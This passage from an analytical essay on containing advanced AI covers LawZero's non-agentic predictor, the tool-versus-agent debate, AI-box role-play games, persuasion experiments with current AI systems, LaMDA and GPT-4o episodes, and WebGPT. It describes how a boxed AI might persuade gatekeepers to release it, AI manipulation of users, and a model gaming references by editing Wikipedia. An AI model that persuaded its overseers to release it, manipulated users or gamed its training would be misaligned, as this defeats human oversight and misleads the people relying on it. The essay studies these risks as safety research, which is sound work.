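The definitions of R and C divide all possible predictors into groups with similar training loss. If developers created predictors at random, as they do when they initialize a network before training, some share of each group would be dangerous. R is the largest of these shares. C is the greatest factor by which training could increase the dangerous share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

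The proof takes a few lines of algebra. The conclusion depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small, and Bengio and colleagues give informal reasons for thinking they are. They consider only harms that would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and the harm would occur only if the predictor wrongly approved 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

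They stress that this number is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. But one would expect independence to fail. A predictor that had learned to regard emotional dependence as harmless could approve all 10,000 messages because of that one mistake. An inner optimizer would also make coordinated errors for a single reason. R might still be small, but the chatbot example does not show how small.

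The argument that C is small has a similar gap. Training never rewards harm directly, so Bengio and colleagues argue that there is no reason for it to concentrate on dangerous predictors. But goal-directed reasoning may be an efficient way to make good predictions, which is the usual worry about acquired goals. Training could then favor such reasoning without ever rewarding its effects. The theorem allows for accidental connections of this kind but assumes that they remain limited.

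A simpler argument does not need C or R. With enough computing power, the predictor should approach the Bayesian posterior, so if the guardrail would be safe when run with the exact posterior, the real system should become safe too. This argument covers only the end of an ideal training process, and real training stops earlier. Danger here is also judged by what the data imply, so a hazard that left no trace in the data might not be covered by either argument.

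### Objections and evidence

One objection Bengio and colleagues discuss is that a model's answers may not reflect what it has represented internally, a problem known as eliciting latent knowledge. They reply that the Explainer has to state its reasons in ordinary language, and that the predictor assigns each reason a probability. A false explanation would usually conflict with other statements and increase the training loss. They concede that some knowledge may never appear in words, so this only partly solves the problem.

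Another objection is that a competitive AI must run searches, use tools and carry out experiments. The proposed answer is to give those jobs to the scaffold, whose goals are written in code, while the predictor only supplies probabilities. The safety case does not cover this combined system. It also leaves out deliberate misuse, honest errors, maliciously selected training data and groups of predictors that influence one another.

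The paper reports no experiments. It sets requirements for contextualization but does not give a finished method for it. It also calls for a predictor trained from scratch, although the researchers say adapting an existing language model could give useful evidence. They suggest training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, while finding none would be weaker evidence in its favor, because the search might have missed them.

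The two designs differ in what they ask of their operators:

| | Counterfactual oracle | LawZero's predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Source of training signal | Real outcomes after answers that nobody read | A fixed collection of past records |
| Protection against rewarding manipulation | A random draw hides every answer that earns a score | Effects of published answers never enter the training run |
| World described by the answer | One where nobody reads it | The real one, including the effects of publication if asked |
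| Several self-confirming forecasts | Avoids them by hiding the answer | Finds them and leaves the choice to a written rule |
| Main cost | Lost answers and slow learning | Converting the data and approximating a posterior too complex to calculate exactly |
| What operators must secure | The random draw and the scoring system | The data, the starting assumptions and the training process |
| Goals acquired in training | Offers no separate protection | Argues that dangerous ones are rare, on untested assumptions |

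LawZero's design is more practical in daily use because operators can read every answer the guardrail allows and ask what publishing it would do. The counterfactual oracle has a much simpler safety argument, since its operators need to trust a random draw and a scoring machine rather than an entire account of how training works, as LawZero's must.

### A guardrail for agents

LawZero intends the predictor for more than answering questions. In its announcement of the paper (LawZero, 2026), it presents the predictor as a way to monitor other AI systems and block actions that may cause harm. It also says it is currently researching agents built on the predictor. An agent could propose to send an email or run a program, and the predictor would estimate the risk before the scaffold allowed the action. The whole system would act in the world even if the predictor had no goals.

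This use relies more heavily on the weakest parts of the argument. The theorem compares giving an answer with staying silent, and assumes that silence is the cautious choice. For an agent halfway through adjusting a chemical plant, stopping could be more dangerous than continuing. Bengio and colleagues recognize this and say that such systems need a separate safe default.

The definition of harm also becomes harder to get right. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition able to withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They say theirs can be imperfect because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis. But a capable agent searching for actions the guardrail permits would put the definition under that kind of pressure. If the definition left out some serious harm, even a perfectly honest predictor would let it through.

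The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the programme would run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI, and that its method falls short for practical and theoretical reasons. It also questions the idea of a system that can predict the world but not model itself. The 2026 design largely answers this objection, because it represents the predictor's published answers and their effects. The broader criticism is harder to dismiss once the predictor becomes part of an agent.

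Timing is another difficulty. LawZero would have to train a new kind of system from scratch and make it capable enough to judge the plans of the strongest agents. A system much weaker than those agents could be completely honest and still fail to recognize a harmful plan.

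## The case that AI built to answer questions will be turned into agents

LawZero is already researching agents built on its question-answering predictor. Other writers had argued years earlier that any useful question-answering AI would be turned into an agent. Limiting an AI to answering questions might be safe, they argued, but the limit might not last because the AI's owners would gain so much by lifting it. The argument goes back to a 2012 proposal that seemed to make the oracle's box unnecessary.

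### Karnofsky's map service

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a critique of the organization now called MIRI. One of his complaints was that the institute assumed an advanced AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no goal that tricking her would serve.

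Karnofsky argued that tools and agents share a first step, calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. They differ only in the next step, where a tool displays that action and its likely effects and an agent carries it out. Wherever programmers can separate the two steps, they can choose to have the software display the action instead of carrying it out. He thought this was possible in nearly all existing software and wanted the tool to be the "default picture" of AGI.

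He distinguished this tool from the oracles he had read about, which were agents, either hostile and trapped in a box or carefully designed to want to help. His tool would have no goals of its own, so it would not need to be contained. It might misread the chemist's question and rank the wrong molecule first, but it would not try to deceive her. It could also help researchers work out how to build a safe agent.

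Karnofsky answered several objections. If a tool needed more data, he said, it could specify what data it needed and why, and people could stop reviewing kinds of request that had proved reliable. If it needed to improve itself, the process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce a new tool. Some people also told him that developers racing for power would build agents anyway. He replied that anyone so reckless would ignore safety theory too, so the remedy was security measures to stop them.

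That answer doesn't cover a careful company that drops one approval after another because each has become a nuisance. Karnofsky, the main advocate of tool AI, allowed for this in his own plan and did not expect every tool to remain a tool. In a later exchange with Yudkowsky, he proposed that people examine a program's plans, adjust the program until the plans look safe, and carry them out by other means. Once the program had proved reliable, he said, "more automation may be called for".

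### Yudkowsky's reply

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky granted that a "planning oracle", his name for the proposal, might be the best design. But he denied that it was an obvious choice or that it would let its builders avoid the hard problems of making an agent safe.

Google Maps can find a good route because programmers already know efficient ways to search a road network. A general planner would have to find its own search methods, and its plans would depend on those methods as well as on the goal. Yudkowsky's example was Rubik's Cube. Anyone can check a solution by turning the faces, but researchers took about thirty years to produce a program that solves every position in at most 20 moves. To outdo people at such problems, a planner would need to do original research and write its own code.

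Displaying the result is also hard. If a planner outputs a DNA sequence for a protein that is supposed to cure cancer, the chemist may have no way to check that it will. She can ask for an explanation, but every plan has countless effects, and the program has to select which to mention. Yudkowsky imagined a plan to free up computer storage by overwriting everyone's music. Unless the program has information about how much people value music, its summary may leave this out. Rewarding the program for explanations that users find convincing would bring back the incentive to manipulate them.

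Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's picture of ordinary software. A computer doesn't ask permission to reallocate memory, and a car doesn't ask before it adjusts the fuel mix. People notice the programs that consult them and overlook the far larger number that don't. Programmers leave people out when consulting them takes too much effort or adds too little, which he thought was more often the case.

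Karnofsky conceded that search and explanation were not trivial problems, and that AGI might require a very different approach from normal software. But he thought engineers were good at building interfaces that make complicated programs understandable. He and Yudkowsky disagreed, for example, about the winning entry in a Netflix contest to predict film ratings, which blended 107 algorithms. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could say why it recommended a film, while Karnofsky suspected its builders had good ways to find out, though neither man had checked.

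Two years later, the forum post *Tools want to become agents* described how even an honest tool might become an agent. Suppose the drug company asks its tool for the fastest way to test 500 molecules using whatever the company owns, which includes the tool itself. The best plan may well be to connect the tool to the laboratory robot and have the tool run the tests. The tool could recommend this without any wish to escape.

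### Why acting pays

The fullest version of the argument is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, first published in 2016 and expanded since. Its economic claim, one of two, is that a system that acts will usually outcompete one that waits for a person.

The argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the slowest part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, improving the program can at most double the speed of those decisions.

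The following figures are invented. A task at the drug company has 100 steps, and the chemist needs five minutes to check and approve each one.

| AI's time per step | Total with approvals | Total without approvals | Speed gained by dropping approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 41 h 40 min | 33 h 20 min | 1.25 times |
| 5 minutes | 16 h 40 min | 8 h 20 min | 2 times |
| 1 minute | 10 h | 1 h 40 min | 6 times |
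| 6 seconds | 8 h 30 min | 10 min | 51 times |

With the slow AI, the approvals are a minor expense. With the fast one, they take up nearly the whole working day.

Approvals also catch mistakes. Suppose the AI gets 1% of steps wrong and the chemist catches nine mistakes in ten. About 90% of runs finish without an error with her checks, compared with 37% without them. But without her, the AI is fast enough to try again. At ten minutes a run, it would take about 27 minutes on average to produce a flawless one, so the company would still save most of a day by leaving her out. This assumes that somebody notices the failed runs and that they do no damage, which people worried about AI safety doubt.

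Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players chose among moves the program suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games, and the players' main remaining job was to prepare openings. People who seldom overrule a machine also lose the skill to do so, and end up approving whatever it proposes.

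Gwern adds that customers want results rather than advice. A driver, for example, wants good directions only in order to arrive. Gwern accepts that regulation or fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents in some fields, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

The argument is strong against requiring approval for every step, but much weaker against human control in general. If only four of the hundred steps are hard to undo, the chemist could approve just those, and the fast AI would finish in half an hour. Many companies would accept the extra twenty minutes to have the most important steps checked. But the company would still have built an agent, and it would be relying on someone to know in advance which steps are hard to undo.

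### Why acting may improve the answers

Gwern argues that agents will also be better at answering questions, because a system that can choose its own data, computation and experiments learns more from the same resources.

Suppose a company wants to find the lowest dose of a compound that is toxic to cells, to the nearest milligram, and knows it lies between 1 and 1,000 milligrams. A system that learns from tests at random doses would need on the order of 1,000 results. A system that chooses each dose can test the middle of the range, see whether the cells die, and halve the range each time, which takes 10 tests. In general, the number of tests grows with 1/ε for random data but only with log(1/ε) for well-chosen data, where ε is the tolerated error. This assumes that no test gives a misleading result, and real savings are usually smaller.

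Gwern finds the same advantage at many levels. A neural network can choose which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to work on a hard case and which examples to train on next. Other programs can choose the network's design. Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. It then improved from professional strength to well beyond any human player by playing against itself and reaching positions that were not in those records.

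Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and just give answers. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. He acknowledges that agents are harder to build and may need far more computing power to train, but he expects agents' advantage over tools to grow as tasks get harder.

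Much of this evidence concerns choices made inside a computer. A network that selects its own training examples can still become a finished system that only displays a molecule. AlphaGo played against itself in software, and a company could sell the result as a program that suggests moves. A tool can also recommend each experiment for the chemist to run, and in the toxicity example she would still need only 10 tests. The technical claim therefore counts against an answer-only system mainly where learning requires more real-world actions than people can carry out or approve. Elsewhere, the main disadvantage of such a system is having to wait for a person.

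Agent-like training may still leave goals in a system that is only supposed to answer questions. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that engineers cannot get docile tools just by wanting them, because AIs tend to behave more like agents as training makes them more effective. It adds that companies also deliberately make AIs into agents because users want them.

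Gwern even doubts that Google Maps is a tool. Google presumably runs constant experiments on users to increase usage and advertising revenue, and the routes Maps suggests change the road traffic it then measures. The system as a whole acts on the world and adjusts to the results, although each driver sees only a map. LawZero's later rule against keeping whichever version had the best effects would forbid this kind of tuning.

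### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, whose faith in confinement Vinge had attacked in 1993, disputed the idea that AI development must end in one powerful agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes a model called comprehensive AI services, in which AI systems perform tasks for people, which can include developing new AI systems. Over time, the range of services could grow to cover nearly everything people want done, at a superhuman level.

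At the drug company, one service might propose molecules, another predict their toxicity and a third plan their synthesis. If the company needed something new, a development service would build it. Some of these services might be agents, which Drexler treated as one class of product among others. He claimed that nobody needs a single general agent to get the benefits, and that "AGI agents offer no compelling value" beyond what services provide.

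This partly answers Gwern's economic claim. Drexler argued that people could guide and monitor AI research without taking part in its fast inner loop. In the invented example, the chemist would choose the disease and decide which molecule goes to trial, without approving the steps in between. Drexler also saw little competitive pressure to hand strategic decisions to machines. A company gains much more by testing molecules faster than by choosing its strategy in a second instead of a week. He conceded that applications that act directly on the world raise different concerns from basic research.

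Drexler also had an answer to Yudkowsky's worry about persuasive advice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one treatment plan would save 100 patients if the company adopted it but has a 20% chance of being accepted, while another would save 60 and has a 90% chance. A system that maximizes the expected number of patients saved recommends the second plan, because its expected number is 54 and the first plan's is 20. The system can also raise its score by finding wording that makes acceptance more likely. A system that scores each plan only by what would happen if the company adopted it recommends the first plan, and persuasive wording doesn't raise its score. But Drexler admitted that competition might still favor advisers whose messages are "perversely appealing".

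The model's weak point is coordination between services. Somebody has to divide a project into tasks, pass results along and notice when the plan has stopped making sense. If people do this, they become the slow step again. If a service does it for any project a customer brings, that service looks a lot like the general agent Drexler thought unnecessary. Bostrom had raised a related difficulty in *Superintelligence*, arguing that software that learns new tasks by itself has a great advantage because the economy contains too many changing tasks for anyone to write special software for each. Drexler's development service would meet that need without a general agent, provided that building a new service remains easier than asking one system to do everything.

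He did not claim that his model was safe. He warned that advanced services could empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build, and said that the conditions for avoiding unplanned agent-like behavior needed further study.

### What each side predicted

| | Expectation | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | AGI will work as a tool by default, and AI capable of powerful self-improvement will not arrive before strong tools do | Developers offer their most capable systems mainly as agents |
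| Yudkowsky | Software will act without asking wherever human advice costs more than it adds, and the reasoning of advanced AI will be hard to follow | People routinely approve each action of capable systems, using explanations they can check |
| Gwern | Users of agents will outcompete users of tools, and agents will also give better answers | Answer-only systems hold their own in open markets and on the hardest questions |
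| Drexler | Many bounded services will supply general capability, and people will keep the strategic decisions | Customers prefer one general agent and let it set long-range goals |

Some evidence would fit more than one of these. Suppose a company sells an AI that works on a customer's software for six hours, running code and fixing its own mistakes, before submitting the result for review. Gwern could count it as an agent that won because it didn't wait for approval, while Drexler could count it as a bounded service under human guidance. To decide between them, one would need to know what range of jobs customers give the same system, how long it works before anyone checks it, and who chooses its goals.

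Either interpretation is a problem for the oracle proposals. Armstrong's box was supposed to let an AI affect the world only through the text a person reads, but even a narrowly bounded service that runs code has another way to affect it.

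## Can a human gatekeeper refuse? The AI-box games and persuasion experiments

Vinge and Chalmers expected a superintelligence to talk its way past its keepers. For about twenty years, most of the evidence on whether a gatekeeper can refuse came from a role-playing game. More recently, researchers have measured how well real AI systems persuade people, though the people in those studies weren't acting as gatekeepers.

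### Yudkowsky's game

Yudkowsky devised the AI-box game in 2002 because people kept telling him they would leave an AI sealed up until it convinced them it was safe. He replied that securing the hardware wouldn't help, because humans are not secure. They answered that they could always say no, and couldn't imagine anything an AI might say to change their minds. Yudkowsky wrote in a mailing list message that July, *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, that the point of the game was "to show that they are wrong". He would play the AI himself, and if he failed to talk his way out, he would pay the gatekeeper $10.

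Yudkowsky wrote down a full set of rules after the first two games:

- The players talk by text for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper has to keep taking part.
- The AI player may lie, and may promise or threaten anything within the story. Real-world bribes and threats break the rules. The only money at stake is a sum that the AI player pays on losing.
- The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. A trick that gets the gatekeeper to type "you are out" doesn't count. Nor does persuading the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape.
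- The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character.
- The AI player decides what happens in the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer and the AI player supplies one, the cure works.
- A single gatekeeper has sole authority over the release and may not consult friends or insist on a committee.
- Neither player reveals anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

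The only agreed rules in the first two games were secrecy and the two-hour minimum, but Yudkowsky says he followed the limits on the AI player in both.

It seems the gatekeeper can win easily by typing "no" for two hours. The AI player has only human intelligence and little time. But the rules also remove much of what would protect a real guard. The drug company's chemist could wait overnight before deciding, ask a colleague or test whether the promised molecule works. Under Yampolskiy's protocol, she couldn't release the AI at all. The game therefore covers a narrow situation, in which one person who is free to refuse talks openly for hours with somebody determined to persuade them.

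A win for the AI player is also stronger evidence than a loss. If an ordinary person can persuade a gatekeeper, a superintelligence presumably can too, but a superintelligence might still succeed where a person fails.

Yudkowsky won the first game against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and the second, with $20 at stake, against David McFadzean in July. He reported three more in a 2008 essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*. People had offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, and he accepted three offers after checking that the players could afford to lose. He won one game, lost the next two and then stopped, because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose. His only hint about his method was that he used no clever trick and "just did it the hard way".

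Russell Wallace, one gatekeeper who beat him, took the question of release seriously throughout. But he wrote that "at no point was I on the verge of doing it", according to a critical wiki article, *AI-box experiment*.

### Later games

According to LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 games, with no time limit and against people he had approached himself. This is the longest reported series and the least documented. The entry reports that gatekeepers released the AI on "many - but not all" occasions across Corwin's and Yudkowsky's games, but gives no count of Corwin's wins.

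A forum user called Tuxedage left a fuller record. He lost a game as the AI in January 2013. That September, he reported in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* that he had won once as gatekeeper and once as the AI. A reader who saw the log of his win as the AI confirmed that the game followed the rules. Tuxedage then sold two more games to the highest bidders, to find out whether he had won by skill or luck, and lost both. He later reported another win and gave his record as three wins and three losses. That total appears to include his win as gatekeeper, so he won two of his five games as the AI.

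lessdazed, another forum user, lost a game with a stake of 50 "karma", the forum's reputation points. The players halved the bet afterwards because the outcome had depended on details of the story they hadn't settled in advance.

Two other accounts are unusually open. With the gatekeeper's consent, pinkgothic published the log of a win in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (2015), although the players had to reconstruct part of it from memory. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (2024), a software engineer describes releasing the AI, played by a housemate called Ra, after about four hours. The engineer had thought it impossible to lose to anyone of roughly equal ability. The two kept their conversation secret and had not announced the game publicly in advance.

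| Date | AI player | Gatekeeper | Stake | What the gatekeeper did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | $10 | Released the AI |
| July 2002 | Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | $20 | Released the AI |
| By 2008 | Yudkowsky, three games | People who had offered money | Thousands of dollars | One released the AI, two refused |
| Not stated | Justin Corwin, 26 games | People he approached | Not stated | Unverified: "many - but not all" released the AI |
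| Not stated | lessdazed | Normal_Anomaly | 50 karma, later 25 | Refused |
| January 2013 | Tuxedage | Not stated | Not stated | Refused |
| September 2013 | Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | Not stated | Refused |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | Not stated | Released the AI |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei | $300 to play, $750 if the AI won | Refused |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | $300 to play, $750 if the AI won | Refused |
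| After September 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | Not stated | Released the AI |
| 2015 | pinkgothic | An acquaintance | Not stated | Released the AI |
| 2024 | Ra | The author of the account | None | Released the AI |

Excluding Corwin's series, the gatekeeper released the AI in seven of the 14 games in the table. This is not a usable estimate of how often gatekeepers give in, because nobody knows how many games went unreported.

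### How good the evidence is

The people Yudkowsky was arguing with said that nothing could persuade them once they had made up their minds. One real loss by someone equally certain is enough to show that such certainty is unreliable, however many other gatekeepers hold out.

pinkgothic's game is the best example, because anyone can read the log. Beforehand, the gatekeeper put the chance of losing at 0% and promised to keep the AI in the box by any means. One reader commented that he would never have done what this gatekeeper did, but that the log convinced him somebody would. He was probably right on both counts. A box with many possible gatekeepers is only as safe as the one most willing to open it.

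Other gatekeepers were just as confident. Alexei gave Tuxedage a 2% chance of winning, and the anonymous gatekeeper gave him less than 1%. Both gatekeepers won but said they had come close to losing, and afterwards they put his chances against an average person at 80% and 90%. Alexei concluded that failing to think of a persuasive argument is a terrible way to estimate whether one exists. These testimonials may be generous, though, because each man had paid $300 for the experience, and Tuxedage himself wondered whether they were rationalizing the purchase.

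Most of the other results are hard to interpret because, without a transcript, nobody can tell why a gatekeeper gave in. Some may have wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI, and others may have been tired of the game. A commenter on the 2024 account pointed out that a gatekeeper could even have agreed to pretend. Yudkowsky kept his transcripts private so that readers couldn't read them and decide that they would have resisted, and the reaction to pinkgothic's log shows that this worry was reasonable.

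Simple measures could have reduced this doubt. The same commenter suggested that a trusted third party read each log and answer a few questions, such as whether the AI player had offered a real bribe. In 2002 Hal Finney proposed that other people interview the gatekeeper in public before the game, so that everyone could see how firm the refusal was. Tuxedage came closest to such scrutiny by letting outsiders check some of his logs. For some other games, even the result is uncertain. In the discussion of pinkgothic's post, one reader credited a player called Khoth with a win, and a reply that apparently came from Khoth denied it.

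Losing also has little consequence for the gatekeeper. Everyone knows that typing "you are out" releases nobody, so a gatekeeper may yield to an argument that would fail if lives depended on the answer. The results partly support this objection. Gatekeepers released the AI in only one of the five games where they stood to lose hundreds or thousands of dollars, compared with six of the other nine.

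Five games are too few to settle the matter, and money wasn't the only difference. Yudkowsky had originally agreed to play only people who seriously proposed boxing an AI and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. He thought the people who later offered him thousands of dollars were merely curious. Alexei had a week and a half to prepare and played under a changed rule that let him decide the facts of the story. The anonymous gatekeeper had studied Tuxedage's earlier posts and used them to guess his methods. Preparation may have helped these two more than the money did, which would suggest that training guards could be useful.

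The players were also self-selected. Nearly all already took the dangers of AI seriously and enjoyed arguing about them on forums, so they may have been unusually willing to accept an argument's conclusion, whatever it was. The critical wiki article *AI-box experiment* claims that Yudkowsky won against his own followers and lost to outsiders, though it offers little evidence for this division. It also observes that many people hold on to their beliefs no matter what anyone tells them, a trait that would be quite useful in a gatekeeper.

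Selective reporting could distort the tally even more, because a gatekeeper who loses has a more surprising story to tell than one who refuses for two hours. One commenter on the 2024 account had won as gatekeeper and suspected that other winners rarely mentioned it. If every gatekeeper who lost wrote about it but only one in ten winners did, the seven published refusals would represent seventy, and the true rate of release would be 7 in 77, or about 9%.

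Another commenter suggested looking at prisons, where inmates talk to guards every day and very rarely talk their way out. A reply listed several escapes, though the ones it described did not involve persuading a guard. The comparison is useful mainly because prisons have safeguards that the game almost entirely removes. Guards work in shifts, answer to supervisors, face punishment for opening the wrong door and usually need a colleague to open the next one.

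### Persuasion experiments with real AI systems

In all these games a person played the AI, but researchers can now test real systems. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI systems with skilled human persuaders. The researchers ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, and registered their plans before collecting data.

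In the first three experiments, online participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. They exchanged messages, typically for 14 minutes, with a partner who argued for that position. Then they rated their agreement again. The partner was either a person or an AI, and the researchers didn't tell participants which. A control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic. The researchers used models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and instructed them to persuade by providing information.

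All the human persuaders except the ordinary online workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the topics and had about eight paid hours to research them. The table shows how many points further each group moved people than the control conversation did, and how much further the AI moved people than each group did.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
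|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters still lost to the AI after eight hours of coaching, in which they practiced against it, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and could look up what the AI would have written in their place. The researchers also estimated each persuader's effect separately in the first two experiments, and no human's estimated effect exceeded the AI's.

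A gatekeeper starts out opposed to release, so the results for people who initially disagreed are especially relevant. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of them supported the position after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. But changing a rating of a government policy in an online survey has no consequences, and many of these people had probably never committed to a view.

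The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It answered almost at once with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

This is the best experimental support so far for limiting what a boxed AI can write. The restriction removed about a third of the AI's effect, but the AI was still as persuasive as elite debaters who had practiced for hours, which is much too persuasive for a boxed AI. Nobody has tested the "yes" and "no" answers that Armstrong and Yampolskiy had in mind, which would reduce the AI's influence far more.

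The experiments also suggest that a guard can't rely on noticing lies. People whose partners made a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to think the partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. The drug company's chemist knows more about enzymes than most survey participants know about policy, so she would catch more errors in her own field. She might do no better than they did on questions outside it, and an AI asking for release could easily move the conversation there.

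### From a donation to a release

In the fourth experiment, each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, while the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

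A current AI system, though far short of superintelligence, can outperform professionals at getting strangers to act, using only text and in about ten minutes. This is evidence against the idea that a guard would be safe until AI became vastly more intelligent than people. It also suggests that experience with human persuaders may not prepare a guard for an AI.

But the donors had little reason to refuse. Most people approve of giving to a children's charity, the money was a small windfall, and nobody had told them to keep it. A guard would know they were talking to an AI that might be dangerous, and would have instructions never to release it. Most of the AI's advantage also came from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. A guard either releases the AI or doesn't, so the share of people who gave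 matters more here than the average gift.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months after the first. This fading seriously limits persuasion as a way to change public opinion, but it doesn't make a gatekeeper safer, because a release needs only one moment of agreement. SoundLogic, who released Tuxedage in 2013, no longer stood by the decision after thinking it over.

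A guard also has to refuse many times. Suppose a guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of yielding in any one conversation. Over 1,000 conversations, the chance of a release is about 63%. If two guards must both agree to a release and each yields independently, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Real guards wouldn't be independent, since an argument that works on one may work on the other, but requiring two would still help. Yudkowsky listed games with a committee of gatekeepers as possible experiments but said he didn't have time to run them.

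The most direct test would put a current AI system in the box and give trained guards a real reason to refuse. Nobody appears to have published such a controlled experiment. The results would be hard to interpret, because a model that recognized the setup as a game might not try very hard, or might try things it wouldn't try otherwise. A single refusal can't show that guards in general would refuse, as when an open-source maintainer resisted an agent's pressure in a UK AI Security Institute test.

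An unplanned case began at Google in 2021, when the engineer Blake Lemoine started testing whether LaMDA, the company's conversational language model, produced discriminatory or hateful language. Over months of conversation he came to believe that it was sentient. He argued this to managers, who rejected the claim, and he introduced the model to a lawyer. In June 2022 he took the story to the press and published conversations with LaMDA. Google put him on leave for breaking confidentiality and dismissed him in July.

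Lemoine was in a position much like a gatekeeper's. He had privileged access to LaMDA and was supposed to look for faults in it, but he became its advocate. LaMDA was much weaker than current models, and nobody has shown that it was trying to persuade him of anything. He didn't release it, and his employer overruled him. His case suggests that even a weak system can win over individual testers, but also that an organization can still refuse after one of its testers has been won over.

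Pressure can also fall on an organization rather than an individual gatekeeper. Abram Demski, in *abramdemski's Shortform*, claims that OpenAI shut down GPT-4o, a chatbot model, and that users who had become strongly attached to it succeeded in getting it back. He blames the model for manipulating them. His evidence is second-hand, and customers often campaign for discontinued products that cannot manipulate anyone. Whatever the cause, the pressure in his example came from customers the company wanted to keep.

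## Would developers accept the limits? How language models became agents

Babcock and colleagues doubted that developers in a race would accept heavy containment, and they designed lighter versions for teams that wouldn't. Nobody could test that doubt until companies had an AI that people wanted to use. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. At first it only returned text, which made it close to an oracle, although nobody had chosen that design for safety. Less than three years later, it could operate its own computer. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic published their reasons and the risks they expected at each step.

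### A browser for better answers

The first step came a year before ChatGPT, when *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) adapted OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to look things up before answering questions. The model received a written summary of the page it was on and had to reply with one command from a short list. It could search with Microsoft's Bing, follow a link, go back, scroll, find a phrase, quote a passage as a reference, or stop and write its answer. The software ignored any other reply, and the model could take at most 100 actions per question.

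Nakano and colleagues gave the question-answering model a browser because this improved its answers. The model could use up-to-date pages, and human judges could check a claim against the quoted passage instead of researching it themselves. The judges preferred the best model's answers to those of people using the same browser 56% of the time. The acknowledgments credit Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano with suggesting the project. Christiano knew the oracle proposals well, having taken part in the debate over Armstrong's counterfactual oracle two years earlier.

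Nakano and colleagues discussed the danger and cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. If the model could fill in forms, they wrote, it might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. Training would probably reinforce the trick if the model stumbled on it, even if no human demonstrator had done it. They considered the risk from WebGPT very low because it could only send searches and follow existing links, and it was far too weak to get around those limits. But they thought the "burden of proof of safety" for giving models web access, even during training, should increase as models became more capable. They suggested tripwire tests as one way to catch bad behavior early.

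This argument is sensible, but it depends on a particular model being weak. It has to be made again for each stronger model, and by then people may already rely on the access.

Even WebGPT's short list of commands let information out. If the drug company's system searched for an unpublished molecule, the search would reveal the molecule to Microsoft. In Lampson's terms, a search query is a legitimate channel, and the leak could happen without any bad intent.

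### From text to tools

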